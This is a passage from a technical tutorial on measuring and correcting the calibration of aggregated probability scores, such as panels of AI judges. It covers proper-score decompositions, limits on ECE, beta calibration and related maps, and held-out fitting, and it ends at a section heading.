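A calibration map can lower a proper score only so far. To see the limit, group the cases by their stated probability S, and let C be the fraction of the cases with that S in which yes is true. Within a group, the formula for the expected Brier score applies with p = S and q = C. Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = average of (S − C)² + average of C(1 − C)

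The first part, the calibration loss, disappears if a map replaces every S with its C. The second part, the refinement loss, depends on how well the score separates true cases from false ones. It is zero only if every group is all true or all false, and large if the groups are mixed. Silva Filho and colleagues credit Sanders (1963) with this split for the Brier score, and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) with extending it to proper scores. For log loss, the refinement part is the average entropy of C, −C ln C − (1−C) ln(1−C), and the calibration part is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of S from C, which measures how far one probability is from another.

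For the five copies, the Brier score is 0.292 and the log loss is 1.285. Miscalibration accounts for 0.082 of the Brier score and 0.674 of the log loss. The correction removed these parts, leaving a Brier score of 0.210 and a log loss of 0.611.

In an older version of the split, common in weather forecasting, the Brier score is uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate, resolution is the improvement that comes from telling cases apart, and reliability is another name for the calibration loss. If half of the chatbot's answers are correct, the five copies have a Brier score of 0.250 − 0.040 + 0.082. Their overconfidence adds about twice as much to the score as their information lowers it.

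Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide the refinement loss into two parts. The first comes from reducing everything known about a case to a single score, and the second would remain even if the forecaster used all of that information. In their example, the forecast is always 50%, but each case has either a 90% or a 10% chance. The Brier score is 0.25, of which the first part accounts for 0.16 and the remaining 0.09 is unavoidable. In a panel of five judges, the first kind of loss arises because a 60% vote share doesn't show which two judges dissented, and one of them may be much better than the rest. In their simulation, recalibration brought the calibration loss close to zero but left the first part of the refinement loss essentially unchanged, while a score built from more of the data reduced that part substantially.

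In practice, someone has to estimate C from a limited number of cases, and a poor estimate can make the probabilities worse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also tested recalibration on a data set of German credit applicants. It lowered the log loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55, but raised that of a random forest from 0.52 to 0.63 and that of the two models' average from 0.52 to 0.75. The Brier scores changed by about 0.01 or less. They attribute the increases in log loss to distortions in the fitted maps, such as steps. This contrast suggests that the maps pushed a few probabilities too close to 0 or 1, since only the log loss is very sensitive to such errors.

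Sometimes nearly all of a poor score is calibration loss. Raghu and colleagues asked an AI agent, run on Google's Gemma 4 31B, for its confidence at each step of 201 customer-service tasks. Most answers were close to 90%, 95% or 100%. Recalibration improved the log loss by 5.67. A miss at 95% confidence has a log loss of only 3.0, so an improvement that large must come mainly from tasks that failed despite confidence near 100%. After recalibration, the confidences beat a constant forecast of the base rate by just 0.008, so they contained almost no information about which tasks would succeed. The usual ranking measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It changed by only 0.010, because recalibration hardly changes the order of the cases.

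### The lowest loss that a given accuracy allows

The refinement loss also sets a lower bound on the log loss and the Brier score that can be calculated from the accuracy. Among cases with the same score, the best yes-or-no rule picks the likelier answer and is wrong in a fraction m of them, where m is the smaller of C and 1−C. The average of m over all cases is the rule's overall error rate, e.

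1. No map can treat cases with the same score differently, so even after a perfect map the Brier score is the average of m(1−m), and the log loss is the average of H(m) = −m ln m − (1−m) ln(1−m).
2. Since m is at most 1/2, 1−m is at least 1/2, so m(1−m) is at least m/2.
3. H(m) rises from 0 at m = 0 to ln 2 at m = 1/2 and is concave, so it never falls below the straight line between those points, which is 2m ln 2.
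4. Averaging over the cases, the Brier score is at least e/2 and the log loss at least 2e·ln 2.

An aggregate with 80% accuracy therefore cannot get below a Brier score of 0.10 or a log loss of 0.277, whatever map someone applies to it. Information theory has long included both results, stated as upper limits on the error rate. Santhi and Vardy, in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, credit the log-loss version to Hellman and Raviv (1970), who showed that the error rate is at most half the remaining entropy in bits.

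A score reaches the floor only if it divides the cases into certainties and coin flips. For instance, if 60% of the verdicts are certainly right and the other 40% are pure guesses, the accuracy is 80%, the Brier score is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 and the log loss is 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.277.

The loss of a calibrated aggregate also has an upper limit, set by its error rate e. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) gives Fano's inequality, which for two possible answers limits the log loss to H(e). By the same reasoning, the Brier score can be at most e(1−e). At 80% accuracy, a calibrated aggregate must have a log loss between 0.277 and 0.500 and a Brier score between 0.10 and 0.16. A loss above either range shows that the aggregate is miscalibrated, even without a reliability diagram. The corrected five copies are exactly at their upper limits of 0.611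 and 0.210, because all their verdicts are equally reliable and the score doesn't indicate which 30% are wrong.

The error rate e in the floor is that of the best rule based on the score, which may not be the rule that predicts yes above 50%. Suppose lenient judges push every aggregate above 60%. A cut-off at 50% then predicts yes for every case and may be right only half the time, while a cut-off at 75% might be right 80% of the time. A calibration map can move 75% down to 50%, so the relevant floor is 0.277, not the 0.693 implied by the reported accuracy of 50%. The floor is also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which moves the floor for log loss by about 0.018. A published log loss well below the floor still deserves suspicion, which makes the floor a useful check on results for AI panels.

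### What calibration error leaves out

ECE is the only one of the three measures that isolates miscalibration, and it is easy to read. An ECE of 0.286 means that the stated probabilities are off by 28.6 percentage points on average. But ECE is not a proper score, so choosing the aggregate with the lower ECE can mean choosing a useless one. If half of the chatbot's answers are correct, an aggregate that always gives 50% has an ECE of zero. An aggregate that gives 90% or 10% and is right 85% of the time has an ECE of 0.05, but its Brier score is 0.13, which is better than the constant forecast's 0.25. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting ECE alongside proper scores for this reason.

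ECE is also unsigned, so forecasts of 60% and 80% have the same ECE if the true rate is 70%. Like a calibration chart, it depends on whether one uses the probability of yes or that of the winning answer. Suppose half the cases get 90% and come true 75% of the time, while the other half get 10% and come true 5% of the time. Using the probability of yes, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.10. Using the winning answer, every case has a confidence of 90%, 85% of the verdicts are right, and the ECE is 0.05. The second ECE is lower because it pools the overconfident 90% forecasts with the underconfident 10% forecasts, so their errors partly cancel.

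Errors can cancel in the same way within a bin. If half the cases in a bin get 91% and come true 96% of the time, while the rest get 99% and come true 94% of the time, the average stated probability and the observed frequency are both 95%. The bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though every probability in it is off by 5 points. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this cancellation and sampling error as the two weaknesses of binned ECE.

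Sampling error pushes the ECE estimate upward because ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different bins don't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated aggregate is tested on 200 cases spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has only 20 cases, and the observed frequencies miss the stated probabilities by about 7 percentage points on average. The estimated ECE is then about 0.07, although the true value is zero. With 2,000 cases it is still about 0.02. Using more bins reduces the cancellation inside each bin but increases the upward bias.

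No formula can eliminate the bias. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove this in *V-ECE* for the simplest case, a model that always predicts 50%. If the event happens with probability θ, the true calibration error is |θ − 1/2|. The average result of any formula applied to n outcomes is a polynomial in θ. Polynomials are smooth, but |θ − 1/2| has a corner at θ = 1/2, so no polynomial can equal it for every θ.

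Calibration error is especially hard to estimate when aggregates can take any value in a range. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that, near a stated probability c, every estimator of squared expected calibration error can be off by at least c(1−c)/2 on average, however many cases there are. At 50% that is 0.125. No stated value need ever occur twice, so a sample can't distinguish a world where every case near 50% is a coin flip from one where the exact decimals of the score determine each outcome in some erratic way. The aggregate is perfectly calibrated in the first world and badly miscalibrated in the second.

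This worst case is artificial, and it doesn't arise for small panels that cast plain votes. Five equally weighted judges can produce only six different aggregates, so each value can have its own bin, and counting the outcomes in each bin is enough. Panels that average reported probabilities can produce too many different values for this to work.

### Recent estimators

Several recent methods make calibration error less dependent on the choice of bins. *ECESweep*, which *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses for language models, chooses the number of bins automatically, adding more as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next.

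Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, estimates calibration error without bins. It sorts the cases by stated probability and calculates each case's residual, the outcome minus the stated probability. It then multiplies each residual by the next one and averages the products. If the aggregate is calibrated, neighboring residuals are unrelated and their products average zero. If it is miscalibrated, neighboring residuals tend to have the same sign, so the average is positive. For the 98.6% verdicts of the five copies, the products average (0.70 − 0.986)² = 0.082, the calibration part of the Brier score. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it falls far below it only if the miscalibration varies erratically from one stated probability to the next.

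V-ECE, the method of Berta and colleagues, uses the fact that calibration error equals the improvement available from the best possible recalibration. The analyst splits the cases into five parts, fits a recalibration map on four of them and applies it to the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. For the ordinary, absolute ECE, the analyst uses the map only to decide whether each stated probability is too high or too low. If it is too high, the case scores the stated probability minus the outcome, and if it is too low, the outcome minus the stated probability. The estimate is the average of these scores.

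In the five-copies example, the map would lower the 98.6%. The 70% of verdicts that are right then score 0.986 − 1 = −0.014 each, the other 30% score 0.986, and the average is 0.286. Wherever the map moves a probability in the wrong direction, the average score is the negative of the true gap. Mistakes in the map can therefore only lower the expected estimate, whereas noise raises the expected value of a binned ECE.

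The ECE is the sum of overconfidence, from cases where the stated confidence in the favored answer is too high, and underconfidence, from cases where it is too low. For the five copies, all 0.286 is overconfidence. The vote share of five independent 70% judges has an ECE of 0.096, of which 0.093 is underconfidence, from the split votes, and 0.002 is overconfidence, from the unanimous ones. Averaging stated confidence minus accuracy would hide such mixtures, because the two kinds of error offset each other.

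Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on 176 yes-or-no classifiers. To know the true calibration error, they fitted a model of how often each prediction came true and drew new outcomes from that model. Most of the methods that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated the error in at least 69% of the trials, while V-ECE variants did so in at most about a third. For the absolute error, the most accurate estimator was a version of V-ECE that uses beta calibration as its map. Ordinary binning with 15 equally filled bins was about as accurate as V-ECE's default version. Some of the upward-biased estimators were better at ranking classifiers, because a bias shared across classifiers doesn't change their order. Most of these classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the test is weak evidence about aggregates that are off by 20 or 30 points. For errors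 of that size, a few thousand cases and simple bins should be enough.

### Which measures to report together

A useful report gives accuracy, log loss and Brier score before and after calibration, all on cases not used to fit the calibration map. It also gives the ECE, split into overconfidence and underconfidence, with the number of cases and the binning method. Finally, it includes the scores of a forecaster who always states the base rate. If 20% of the answers are correct, that forecaster has 80% accuracy, a log loss of 0.500 and a Brier score of 0.16, so an aggregate with 80% accuracy and a log loss of 0.55 gives worse probabilities, by log loss, than the base rate alone.

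| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy stays the same after calibration, while log loss, Brier score and ECE all fall | The verdicts were fine and the probabilities were wrong, as with the five copies |
| ECE falls, but log loss and Brier score stay the same or rise | The map merged cases that it should have kept apart, or the change in ECE is noise |
| Log loss is far worse than the base-rate forecaster's, but the Brier score is only slightly worse | A small number of near-certain verdicts are wrong |
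| Log loss rises after calibration and the Brier score hardly moves | The map pushed some cases too close to 0 or 1, often because it had too few cases to learn from |
| ECE is near zero, and log loss and Brier score are close to the base-rate forecaster's | The aggregate is calibrated but knows little; it needs better judges or a better rule |
| Log loss is below 2e·ln 2 | The accuracy comes from a poor cut-off, the map saw the evaluation cases, or there is an error in the calculation |

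Small differences between two sets of scores need a margin of error. Both versions of an aggregate cover the same cases, so the right comparison uses the change in each case's loss. An analyst can resample the cases many times with replacement and recalculate the average change in each sample. When Raghu and colleagues did this for their 201 tasks, the improvement in log loss was about 43 times its standard error, and the change in AUROC was about 0.3 times its standard error.

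## The beta calibration map

Beta calibration converts an aggregate's raw score s into a corrected probability p with one formula:

ln(p/(1−p)) = a·ln s − b·ln(1−s) + c

The numbers a, b and c are the same for every case, and an analyst estimates them from cases with known answers. If a = b = 1 and c = 0, the right-hand side is the log-odds of s, so p equals s.

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a panel has scored many chatbot answers, half of them correct. If correct answers are 4.8 times as likely as incorrect ones to get an aggregate score near 80%, the odds that an answer with that score is correct are 4.8 to 1, a probability of about 83%. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem to the aggregate score, whereas the independent-votes rule applies it to the votes.

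Kull and colleagues turn this into a formula by assuming that the scores of the true cases follow one beta distribution and those of the false cases another. A beta distribution is a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 whose height at s is proportional to s^(α−1)·(1−s)^(β−1). The curve is flat if α and β are both 1 and has a single hump if both are greater than 1. If both are less than 1, it is highest near 0 and 1, where overconfident scores cluster.

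1. Among true cases, the height of the curve at s is s^(α₁−1)·(1−s)^(β₁−1) / B(α₁, β₁), where B is the constant that makes the total area 1. Among false cases it is the same expression with α₀ and β₀.
2. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, s^(α₁−α₀)·(1−s)^(β₁−β₀) × B(α₀, β₀)/B(α₁, β₁).
3. Write a for α₁−α₀, b for β₀−β₁, and c for the logarithm of the ratio of the two constants. The likelihood ratio becomes e^c·s^a/(1−s)^b.
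4. If true and false cases are equally common, this ratio is the odds of yes. Its logarithm is the formula above.

For example, let the true cases have α = 3 and β = 1, and the false cases α = 1 and β = 2. Then a = 2, b = 1 and c = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. A score of 80% maps to odds of 1.5 × 0.64/0.2 = 4.8, or the 83% above. A score of 50% maps to odds of 1.5 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.75, or 43%.

If true and false cases are not equally common, the odds are also multiplied by the base-rate odds, which adds their logarithm to c. Kull and colleagues require a and b to be at least zero, so that a higher raw score never leads to a lower corrected one.

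The map works for any pair of score distributions with the right ratio, even if they are not beta distributions, because the formula uses only that ratio. The five judges who repeat one vote have only two possible scores, 98.6% and 1.4%, a distribution nothing like a beta, but the map corrects them exactly. Kull and colleagues found a less extreme case with random forests, a type of classifier that averages many decision trees. On two data sets, beta curves fit the scores of the false cases poorly, but the resulting probabilities were still close to those of a map fitted directly.

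Fitting the ratio directly can also be safer than fitting the two curves. On a data set of glass samples, the two separately fitted curves implied that the probability of yes falls as the score approaches 100%. A direct fit that keeps a and b at zero or above rules that out.

### What each number does

On the log-odds scale, a small increase in the raw score s is multiplied by a·(1−s) + b·s, a weighted average of a and b. This multiplier is close to a for scores near 0 (confident noes), halfway between a and b at 50%, and close to b for scores near 1 (confident yeses).

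The table shows the corrected probability for five raw scores.

| a, b, c | 1% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (no change) | 1% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 9.1% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 29% | 43% | 50% | 57% | 71% |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.01% | 5.9% | 50% | 94% | 99.99% |
| 1, 1, −0.69 | 0.5% | 11% | 33% | 67% | 98% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1% | 18% | 41% | 64% | 91% |
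| 0.5, 1, 0 | 9.2% | 36% | 59% | 82% | 99% |

If a and b are equal and below 1, the map pulls extreme scores towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. On a graph of corrected against raw probability, this map is steep at both ends and flat in the middle. If a and b are equal and above 1, the map pushes scores away from 50%, which corrects underconfidence, and its graph is S-shaped.

The number c multiplies the odds of every case by e^c, so c = −0.69 halves them. This can correct a wrong base rate. In the earlier example, where only 20% of the chatbot's answers are correct, the independent-votes rule gives 93% to a four-to-one vote that should get 76%. Setting a = b = 1 and c = −1.39 corrects the probability for every vote.

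Unequal values of a and b suit aggregates that are wrong at only one end. For example, judges might tend to be taken in by the same fluent but incorrect answers, yet rarely reject a correct answer together. Their confident yeses would then be overconfident, while their confident noes would be well calibrated. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a score of 99% falls to 91% and a score of 1% stays where it is. A map with a = b has only two free parameters. Setting a = b = 0.75 and c = −1.15 gives the same results at both ends but lowers the middle scores further, turning 50% into 24% and 80% into 47%, where the unequal map gives 41% and 64%.

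### Undoing the earlier examples

Multiplying the odds from five copies of a calibrated opinion raises the original odds to the fifth power, so taking the fifth root restores them. In the beta calibration map, this corresponds to a = b = 1/5 and c = 0. For example, a probability of 98.6% has odds of 69 to 1. The fifth root of 69 is 2.33, which gives a corrected probability of 70%. Similarly, 1.4% becomes 30%. The same map corrects opinions of any strength, so 73% returns to 55% and 99.998% returns to 90%. Kull and colleagues give the general version for k copies, a = b = 1/k.

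When the judges copy only partly, the correction is usually approximate. In the panel where each judge adopts a common opinion half the time, the independent-votes rule gives 98.6%, 93% and 70% to verdicts that are right in 90%, 75% and 56% of cases. The beta map with the lowest log loss, which has a = b = 0.475 and c = 0, changes these probabilities to 88%, 77% and 60%, all within 4 points of the actual rates. Letting a and b differ does not help, because this panel treats yes and no alike.

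Averages need the opposite correction. If the base rate is 50% and two calibrated forecasters with independent errors each say 80%, their average is 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time. With a = b = 2 and c = 0, the map squares the odds of 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, which is 94%. It also correctly turns two forecasts of 20% into 6%, and leaves the average at 50% when one forecaster says 80% and the other says 20%. If the base rate were 80%, the correct answer for two forecasts of 80% would be 80%, which the map gives with a = b = 2 and c = −1.39.

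That correction is exact because these forecasters only say 80% or 20%. If one forecaster says 99% and the other 61%, the average is still 80% and the map still gives 94%, although two independent forecasts of this kind justify 99.4%. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids this error, because doubling the average of the two log-odds gives their sum, which is the correct log-odds for the combined forecast.

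If the second forecaster had copied the first, the right values would be a = b = 1. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) models how far to push an average toward 0 or 1, depending on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. A fitted value of a = b therefore carries over to new questions only if the overlap stays about the same.

### Related maps

Several well-known corrections are special cases of beta calibration, and *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes this for the two simplest. Temperature scaling sets a = b and c = 0. Its temperature is 1/a, so the five copies need a temperature of 5. Platt scaling on log-odds sets a = b and leaves c free.

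Psychologists call this two-number version the "linear in log-odds" map. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, trace it to work from 1977 and say earlier users offered no justification for it. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* uses it to describe how people distort probabilities. When the slope is below 1, people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. With a slope of 0.5 centred on 50%, a true probability of 80% becomes a stated 67%. Kull and colleagues show that the inverse of a map with slope a and shift c is another such map, with slope 1/a and shift −c/a. A correction with a = b = 2 therefore turns the 67% back into 80%.

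Many papers call both methods Platt scaling, but Platt's original method multiplies the raw score, not its log-odds, by a constant, adds another constant and treats the result as log-odds. Platt designed it for support vector machines, classifiers whose scores can be any number. The method is exactly right if the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, which is a strange assumption for scores that must lie between 0 and 1.

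If Platt's original map takes probabilities as input, no choice of constants leaves all calibrated scores unchanged. Constants that match the scores as closely as possible around 50% turn 80% into 77% and 99% into 88%. Constants that keep 50% and 99% unchanged turn 80% into 94%.

It also handles overconfidence badly. Suppose an aggregate combines five copies of the same opinion, whose strength varies from case to case. Constants that correctly map a score of 98.6% back to 70% will map a score of 99.998% to only 70.5%, when it should be 90%. The two raw scores are just 1.4 points apart, so a map that works on the raw score can hardly separate them. Their log-odds are much further apart, at 4.2 and 11.

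Silva Filho and colleagues compare Platt's original map with beta calibration on two artificial classifiers, one underconfident and one overconfident, whose log-odds differ by a factor of exactly five. Platt's map improved the underconfident classifier but barely improved the overconfident one. After beta calibration, the two classifiers had almost identical reliability diagrams, because changing a and b can cancel the factor of five. Some miscalibration remained, mostly above 50%, because the true probabilities in this test did not follow any curve in the beta family.

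*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proposes quadratic scaling, an alternative to beta calibration with the same number of constants. Quadratic scaling adds a multiple of the squared log-odds to Platt scaling on log-odds. This correction is exact if the log-odds follow a bell curve in each class, and the squared term vanishes if the two curves have the same width. Berta and colleagues add that using such a map does not require assuming bell curves, because many other pairs of distributions lead to the same formula.

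The squared term can make the corrected probability fall as the raw score rises. For example, if the corrected log-odds are x − 0.1x², where x is the raw log-odds, the corrected probability peaks at 92% for a raw score of 99.3% and falls to 89% for a raw score of 99.9%. Beta calibration cannot do this, because its multiplier always lies between a and b.

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function instead of a parametric formula. It chooses the steps that give the lowest Brier score on the cases used for fitting, so it can follow any curve that never falls. But it gives every case on a step the same probability, which loses some of the distinctions between them. Its first and last steps can also be exactly 0 and 1, and one wrong forecast at either value makes the log loss infinite. Silva Filho and colleagues still prefer non-parametric maps of this type to beta calibration when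 the miscalibration has a complicated shape.

| Map | Log-odds of the corrected probability (x = raw log-odds) | Constants | Can leave calibrated scores unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | a·x | 1 | Yes |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | a·x + c | 2 | Yes |
| Beta calibration | a·ln s − b·ln(1−s) + c | 3 | Yes |
| Quadratic scaling | q·x² + a·x + c | 3 | Yes |
| Platt's original map | g·s + d | 2 | No |
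| Isotonic regression | steps | depends on the data | Only roughly |

The beta-transformed linear pool, a method for combining forecasts, has a similar name but uses a different function, the cumulative curve of a beta distribution.

### The sign of b

Some papers write the formula with a plus sign, as a·ln s + b·ln(1−s) + c. Li does so for panels of AI judges, and *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) for overconfident naive Bayes models. In this version b is normally negative. The map leaves probabilities unchanged when a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, and it is Platt scaling on log-odds when b = −a.

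Mixing the two versions produces wrong probabilities that look plausible. The correction for the five copies is a = 0.2 and b = −0.2 in Li's notation. Putting these values into the formula with the minus sign gives 30% for raw scores of both 98.6% and 1.4%. A quick check is whether a high raw score still gives a higher probability than a low one.

### What the map cannot do

If a and b are both positive, a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected probability. The ranking of the cases therefore stays the same, and so does any measure that depends only on the ranking, such as AUROC. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena* that the refinement loss, which no map can lower, also stays the same if the map never merges two different scores. Beta calibration with positive a and b never merges scores, so it leaves the refinement loss unchanged.

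The map can change accuracy only by changing which raw score maps to 50%. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, that score is 61.8%, so the verdict changes from yes to no for every case between 50% and 61.8%. Accuracy rises if the correct answer in most of those cases is no, and falls if it is yes. For the lenient judges in the earlier example, a = b = 1 with c = −1.10 maps a raw score of 75%, the better cut-off, to 50%, which raises accuracy from 50% to 80%.

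Beta calibration also can't change scores of exactly 0 or 1, because their log-odds are infinite and stay infinite for any positive a and b. This matters for vote shares, since every unanimous panel has a share of 0 or 100%. Li first limits all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, or log-odds of about ±6.9. The software that Berta and colleagues released in 2025 caps log-odds at about ±90, which is sensible for probabilities from a neural network. But if a vote share of 100% is given log-odds of 90, any a = b small enough to bring it below 99% (with c = 0) also brings a share of 80% below 52%.

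A more basic limit is that the beta map cannot fall as the score rises. The correct map would have to fall for the panel that copies a single vote in half of all cases and votes independently in the rest, because its four-to-one verdicts are right more often than its unanimous ones. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) notes that isotonic regression has the same limit, because it assumes the scores are already in the right order. The table compares the best possible versions of both maps for this panel, assuming unlimited data.

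| Vote | Share of cases | Independent-votes rule | Best beta map | Isotonic regression | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 59% | 98.6% | 80% | 79% | 74% |
| 4–1 | 19% | 93% | 69% | 79% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 22% | 70% | 57% | 70% | 70% |
| Log loss | | 0.834 | 0.565 | 0.538 | 0.520 |

The best beta map, with a = b = 0.32, removes about 86% of the avoidable log loss. The whole gain comes from correcting the unanimous verdicts, which lowers the log loss by about 0.31. The other two kinds of verdict get worse and add back about 0.04. For example, calibration moves a four-to-one verdict from 93%, which was correct, to 69%. Quadratic scaling does no better, even though its curve can both rise and fall, because its squared term treats yes and no differently and this panel treats them alike. An analyst with only five equally weighted judges can avoid the problem by counting how often the majority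 was right at each vote split in past cases and using those frequencies as the probabilities.

No calibration map can recover which judges agreed from the aggregate alone. Suppose that judges A and B always cast the same vote, the other three are independent, and all five are right 70% of the time. The independent-votes rule gives 70% to every three-to-two majority for yes. If A and B are in the majority, there are two independent opinions on each side, and the correct probability is 50%. If A and B are the two dissenters, three independent opinions outweigh one, and the correct probability is 84%. The map receives only the 70% in both cases, so the best it can return is their average weighted by frequency, 61%. A rule can separate the two cases if it counts A and B as one judge before it computes the aggregate.

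## Fitting the map on held-out data

To find a, b and c, an analyst needs cases with known answers that played no part in building the aggregate. The fit takes a few lines of code. Most failures come from using the wrong cases or miscoding the scores and labels.

### The fit as a logistic regression

Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, models the log-odds of yes as a weighted sum of input numbers plus a constant. The beta calibration formula already has this form, with ln s and −ln(1−s) as the inputs. Kull and colleagues therefore reduce the fit to a routine that any statistics package contains:

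1. Compute the aggregate s for every case in the calibration split.
2. Replace each s with two numbers, ln s and −ln(1−s).
3. Run a logistic regression of the label (1 for yes, 0 for no) on the two numbers. The two weights are a and b, and the constant is c.
4. If a or b is negative, set it to zero and run the regression again without that input.
5. For a new case, put its aggregate into the formula with the fitted a, b and c.

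The regression fits a, b and c by minimizing log loss on the calibration split. Log loss is convex in these parameters, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. At the minimum, the average corrected probability equals the share of yes labels in the split, which gives a quick check on the code.

Kull and colleagues never got a negative a or b in their experiments, and they mention a regression that keeps both non-negative as an alternative to step 4. If b is zero, the corrected odds can't exceed e^c, however high the raw score. If a and b are both negative, someone most likely coded the labels backwards.

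### A fit by hand

The five judges who all repeat one opinion produce only two raw aggregates, 98.6% and 1.4%, with log-odds of 4.24 and −4.24. Suppose the calibration split has 100 answers, and the panel is right about 68 of them. If the map treats yes and no alike (a = b and c = 0), it multiplies the log-odds by a, and every verdict gets the same corrected probability p of being right. The log loss is then

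−0.68 ln p − 0.32 ln(1−p)

which is smallest at p = 68%. So a × ln 69.2 must equal ln(68/32), which gives a = 0.754/4.24 = 0.178.

The right values are a = 0.2 and p = 70%. On new cases, the fitted map has an expected log loss of 0.612, compared with 0.611 for the perfect map and 1.285 for no correction.

Another sample of 100 cases could produce a less accurate map. The standard error of the observed share is 4.6 percentage points, so about 95% of samples give a p between 61% and 79%, and an a between 0.11 and 0.31. Even a map that returns 79% has an expected log loss of 0.633 and achieves 97% of the possible improvement. The standard error is 9 points with 25 cases and 1.4 points with 1,000.

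### Too few distinct scores

Suppose the analyst fits all three constants to the same 100 cases. The panel said yes to 50 answers, 36 of them correct (72%), and no to the other 50, 18 of them correct (36%). Any map that turns 98.6% into 72% and 1.4% into 36% has the lowest possible log loss. This sets only two conditions on three constants, so infinitely many maps qualify. The table shows three of them and the probability each gives when only two judges reply and the raw aggregate is 84%.

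| a | b | c | Raw 98.6% | Raw 1.4% | Raw 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 72% | 36% | 62% |
| 0.36 | 0 | 0.95 | 72% | 36% | 71% |
| 0 | 0.36 | −0.58 | 72% | 36% | 52% |

The data can't say which is best. The program's starting values or a built-in penalty will settle the matter, often without a warning.

Panels with a few equally weighted judges have a milder form of this problem, as do models that state their own confidence. The AI agent that Raghu and colleagues tested used mainly three values, and three constants can reproduce three observed frequencies exactly, including their noise. The map should have far fewer constants than there are frequently occurring raw scores.

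A related failure arises when the raw score separates right from wrong almost perfectly in a small sample. If all the verdicts in the calibration split are right, the log loss keeps falling as a grows, so a has no best value. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) describes a similar failure with Platt scaling on log-odds, where the slope reached about 80,000 in one small group of cases. Khan and Misri fixed it by limiting the size of each search step.

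### Separate cases for weights, map and evaluation

The independent-votes rule needs an accuracy for each judge. If the analyst estimates those accuracies and fits the map on the same cases, the aggregate looks better than it is.

Suppose each judge votes by flipping a coin and is tested on ten cases. By chance, some get seven right and others three, and the rule reverses the votes of those below 50%. After the reversal, the average judge is right on 62% of these ten cases. A map fitted to the same cases would treat the aggregate as informative, although it carries no information about new cases. The bias shrinks as the number of labelled cases per judge grows, so it matters little for five judges with 500 cases and a lot for 100 judges with 50.

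*Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) measured the effect of fitting both stages on the same data, using a flexible first stage built from decision trees and 200 labelled cases. Fitting the trees and the correction on all 200 gave a log loss of 1.39 on new cases, twice that of always predicting 50%. Fitting each on a separate half gave 0.62. Decision trees can memorise far more than a list of judge accuracies can, so this is close to a worst case for a panel.

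The map must be evaluated on another separate set of cases. In the hand-worked example, the map returns 68% for verdicts that were right 68% of the time in the calibration split, so its calibration error there is zero. On new cases the error is two points. Khan and Misri show how this gap grows as the map becomes more flexible. They recalibrated a model called Laya, which picks one answer from a list of options, on 1,065 synthetic cases sorted into four groups. The table gives the average of the four groups' ECEs.

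| Map | Scored on the cases used to fit it | Scored on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.035 | 0.078 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.108 |

Without any correction the figure was 0.143. Isotonic regression looks perfect on the data it was fitted to but does worst of the three on held-out cases. One group had only 25 cases, which exaggerates the noise, but the ordering by flexibility is expected.

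A panel with estimated weights therefore needs a three-way split, with one part for estimating the judges' accuracies, a calibration split for fitting the map and an evaluation split for computing the scores. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on ensembles of decision trees, used 60%, 20% and 20%. Two parts are enough for vote shares and plain averages, which have no weights to estimate, and for Dawid–Skene, which uses no labels.

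Choosing among several judge panels or kinds of map also takes labels. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) set aside separate labels for ranking the judges, fitting the map and choosing between the finished candidates, and keep a further test set. With m candidates and n cases for choosing between them, they bound the error of the choice by a multiple of √(ln m / n). Cutting the list from 42 candidates to 21 lowers that bound by only about a tenth, while quadrupling the number of cases halves it.

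Random splits can still make a map look better calibrated than it will be on new cases from a different source. Khan and Misri's cases came from seven smaller data sets. When they fitted temperatures on six and tested on the seventh, the average ECE was 0.099, compared with 0.073 for random splits of the same pool. The judges' accuracies and the overlap between judges can also change over time, which no split of old cases will show.

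### Inner folds and cross-fitting

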